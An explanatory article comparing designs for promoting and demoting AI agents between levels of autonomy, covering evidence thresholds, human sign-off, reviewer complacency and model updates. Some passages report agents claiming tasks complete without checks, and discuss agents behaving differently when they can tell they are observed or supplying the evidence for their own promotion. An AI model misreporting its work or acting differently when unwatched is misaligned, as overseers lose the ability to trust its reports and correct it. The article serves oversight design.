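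A $300 mixer that the shop marks as highly important gets a full review even if the agent reports a confidence of 0.99. A $40 kettle gets a spot check at 0.78 and may get no review at 0.90. The model generates the confidence figure, and CHAP leaves the organization to determine how often the model is right at a given confidence. If one model is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.85 and another only 80% of the time, the same cutoff lets through four times as many errors from the second.

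The example promotion rule requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, override and rejection rates below set limits, an expected rate of declined cases, and sign-off by people in specified roles. The protocol deliberately sets none of the limits, because an insurer and a support desk need different ones. This is reasonable for a shared standard, but it means a company could allow a 40% override rate and still comply. The protocol also advises defining a demotion procedure before a system goes into production, but it doesn't provide one.

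Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, so they handle the messages as specified. No one has tested whether organizations that use the protocol make better promotion decisions, and the draft lists studies of real use as future work.

### Network repairs at Microsoft

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* is closer to a working example. Arun Malik of Microsoft's Azure Networking group describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in a cloud network. Their autonomy can vary by type of incident, so they might replace a faulty configuration on their own while engineers still approve every load balancer repair.

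To be promoted, an agent must keep five measures within set limits for a minimum period: correct repairs without human help, repair time, unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the software has to undo a repair, and how often people override the agent. Malik does not publish the limits or the length of the period, or name anyone who approves the promotion.

If failures in one category exceed a limit within a set time, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that category. Suppose the limit is three failures in a batch of 50 repairs. An agent that normally fails 2% of the time would exceed it by chance in about 2% of batches. If its true failure rate jumped to 10%, it would exceed the limit in about 75% of batches. If the overall failure rate spikes, a system-wide fallback can also restrict every agent to giving advice.

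In production, the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes rather than hours. Fewer than 5% of their actions were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. Malik also reports no critical incidents. These are the strongest results for any of the designs, but he doesn't say how many repairs the agents made, so the zero counts could come from a few hundred cases or a million. The agents worked under other safeguards too, including limits on how many devices one action could affect. The results therefore support the system as a whole but do not show how much the promotion and demotion rules contributed.

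### One score or many records

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over its last 50 actions. The score determines which of four tiers the agent is in.

A single score can hide a weak skill. Suppose the refund agent handles 45 small claims correctly but gets three of five fraud cases wrong. Its accuracy, which makes up a quarter of the score, is 94%. With perfect marks on everything else, it would score 98.5, above the 96 needed for the top tier, which gives it full access. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, but that helps only if the fraud mistakes count as safety failures.

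*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) attaches autonomy to individual skills instead. A sales agent could assess new customers alone while its contract negotiations stayed in shadow mode. Some actions, such as legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds, always need approval, however good the agent's record. Because each skill has a separate record, evidence accumulates slowly. If each skill needs 300 clean cases, an agent with 20 skills needs 6,000.

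| Design | Autonomy belongs to | What allows promotion | What causes demotion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Each skill | Formula and human authorization | Automatic limits | Small trial of output quality; promotion untested |
| CHAP | Each version of an agent, in the example rule | Organization's limits and human sign-off | Organization's own procedure | Software tests only |
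| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* | Each category of incident | Five measures | Automatic limits, for one category or all | Production results for the whole system |
| AWS | Each agent | Score over 50 actions | Automatic limits | No measured results |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Each skill | Human decision | Automatic after a severe decline | Untested |

### Slow promotion, fast demotion

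The designs with automatic demotion make it easier to lose authority than to gain it, because leaving a failing system in charge can do lasting harm, while keeping a good one in staging for an extra month wastes some staff time. AWS also requires an agent to score five points above a tier's minimum to enter it, but demotes the agent only if its score falls below the minimum. This keeps an agent near the boundary from repeatedly moving up and down.

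A promotion rule meant to be slow can still be met quickly if it only counts actions. The refund shop gets 1,000 requests a week, so 50 actions take about two working hours. Adding a minimum number of weeks would expose the agent to weekends, sales and new products before promotion.

Fast demotion also has risks. A large network outage could cause many repairs to fail at once and return every agent to advice only, just when engineers have the most faults to fix. Those engineers may also be out of practice after years of automation. Larsen and Moghaddam propose that a department rehearse returning to its old tools before other departments adopt the system, which would show whether people can still do the work.

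Demotion must also apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when its limit shrinks. The software rejects the order because the approval's version number is out of date. The design has passed tests only in simulated trading.

### After a model update

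A system's good record applies only to the version that produced it. CHAP's example rule counts evidence separately for each version of an agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, a follow-up to *The Digital Apprentice*, treat a move to a new underlying model as a demotion because the earlier comparisons involved the old model. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in computer operations, would return a system to shadow mode after any important change in its evidence, interface or working conditions.

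Other designs let an agent keep its authority after an update if certain conditions are met. AWS tests every change to an agent's instructions, settings or tools on prepared cases, including attacks, and a single unauthorized action blocks the release. AWS does not describe resetting the agent's score if the new version passes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the person granting authority list in advance which changes the agent can undergo without losing it. Any other change suspends the agent's authority.

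A full restart is safest but may be impractical. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and the shop needs three months of staging for each promotion, the AI would never leave staging. The shop could instead run the new model on old cases, then in shadow mode for two weeks while the old version keeps working. This would catch a general decline, though probably not a new error that appears once in several thousand requests.

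Authority can also become unjustified even when the AI has not changed. A trading agent tested in calm markets may need human approval in a crash. Zhang and Zhang add the example of a coding agent that moves from testing software to releasing it. The agent has the same tools as before but can do much more damage with them.

### Who signs

*The Digital Apprentice*, CHAP, and Larsen and Moghaddam all require a person to approve a promotion. AWS describes no such approval, so a high enough score is sufficient. Requiring approval helps because somebody has to answer for the decision. One NZ gives every agent a named business owner. Its chief financial officer, for example, owned an agent that reconciled accounts.

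The person who signs off on a promotion may also be the one who most wants it. For example, a manager with a backlog of refunds has a reason to accept weak evidence. None of the designs clearly requires a second signer with no stake in the savings.

A signature is also only as reliable as the evidence supporting it, and the agent often produces that evidence. Zhang and Zhang warn that test results and work histories may come from the same session that would gain authority. They propose a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority that only a new grant from the user can raise, however well the agent performs. They prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if a separate program controls every protected action and correctly judges its effects, but they have not tested a working system.

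In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often a coding agent reported tasks complete without proof. In 45 sessions by one developer, the agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), no person or tool had checked the work between the edit and the claim. The unchecked code may still have been correct. Khan and K S propose requiring proof for at least 95% of completed tasks before agents may build on each other's work, a threshold this agent would miss by a wide margin.

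### When few corrections mean little checking

The correction rate in the Digital Apprentice's formula depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. Suppose the true error rate is 9% and the clerk catches 44% of errors, as experts did when checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. She corrects about 4% of the proposals, so the AI stays within the 5% limit even though its true error rate is almost twice that. A high correction rate can also mislead, as it did with DERM, where most of the second readers' objections turned up no cancer.

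*The Digital Apprentice* notes that a low rate may mean complacency and recommends occasionally planting known errors. Weber and Taneja go further and record how long each reviewer takes, how often she rejects something and whether she opens the evidence. If she approves in seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months, the system no longer admits new versions of that skill without supervision. These signs would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, but not a reviewer who opens every file without reading it.

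Planted errors would expose such a reviewer, and the shop could also use them to correct the formula. Dividing the clerk's 4% correction rate by her 44% catch rate gives the true error rate of about 9%. None of the designs makes this adjustment, which would work only if planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

The other designs do less to guard against reviewers who approve without reading. CHAP warns about mechanical approval but says it cannot prevent people from approving without reading. AWS lowers an agent's safety score when people reject its actions, so a reviewer who rejects nothing leaves the score high. It also plants test cases, but these check the agent rather than the reviewer. The network-operations design uses the override rate for promotion but does not check whether engineers are paying attention.

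### Easy cases and rare ones

A system tested mostly on easy cases can have an excellent record even if it does badly on hard ones. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* warns that a medical system with good average quality may still make its worst errors in high-risk cases. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, found a similar problem in published tests of agents that analyze satellite images. On one set of disaster-mapping tasks, the best agent's accuracy was 7 percentage points below that of an expert-designed solution for tasks of two or three steps, and 56 points below for tasks of eleven or more.

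In another test, skill at answering also did not predict whether an agent would decline impossible tasks. The model that did best on solvable tasks refused only 17% of the impossible ones, while a weaker model refused 90%. Newer models may do better on both, but an organization would still have to measure the two abilities separately.

The network-operations design handles this by escalating faults that look unfamiliar or that the agent has low confidence about. That depends on the software recognizing an unfamiliar case. Weber and Taneja tested a comparable filter, which decides whether a fixed script or a reasoning model should answer a database question. It wrongly sent the script 2.6% of ordinary rephrasings, but 26% of questions near the limit of what the script could handle. A further check on the script's steps missed 11 of 13 such failures, because the script took the right steps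 with the wrong details.

Angelidis and colleagues propose a better test for emergencies, which is to replay old ones. Archives contain the original request, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered, so an agent can be tested on hundreds of rare events without endangering anyone. They would then run the agent in shadow mode during live disasters, use it under supervision, and finally let it do minor tasks autonomously. They leave the emergency services to set the pass marks, and no agent has formally passed even the first stage. The refund shop could also replay its old fraud cases, although its archive would contain only the frauds that somebody discovered.

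### Behavior that changes after promotion

Every promotion rule assumes that a system will behave the same way alone as it did under review. This assumption can fail even without deception by the system. The Digital Apprentice, for example, uses recent human corrections to guide new answers. Once it works alone, it receives fewer of the corrections that helped it earn promotion, so its quality may drift.

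A system might also behave better when it can tell that someone is checking, and some of the designs make this easy. Under CHAP, an agent can look up whether it is in trial or production mode. Larsen and Moghaddam store each skill's level of autonomy in files that the agent reads. In AWS's design, the agent sees more tools after a promotion.

None of the designs measures whether behavior changes in this way. AWS's hidden test cases come closest because the agent is not told which requests are tests, though a capable agent might distinguish artificial requests from real ones. A fixed ceiling limits the damage but does not reveal the change. The refund shop could repeat its blind recheck of 300 claims after promotion. If the second clerk found three errors the first time and 15 the next, the managers should return the claims to staging before they work out why.
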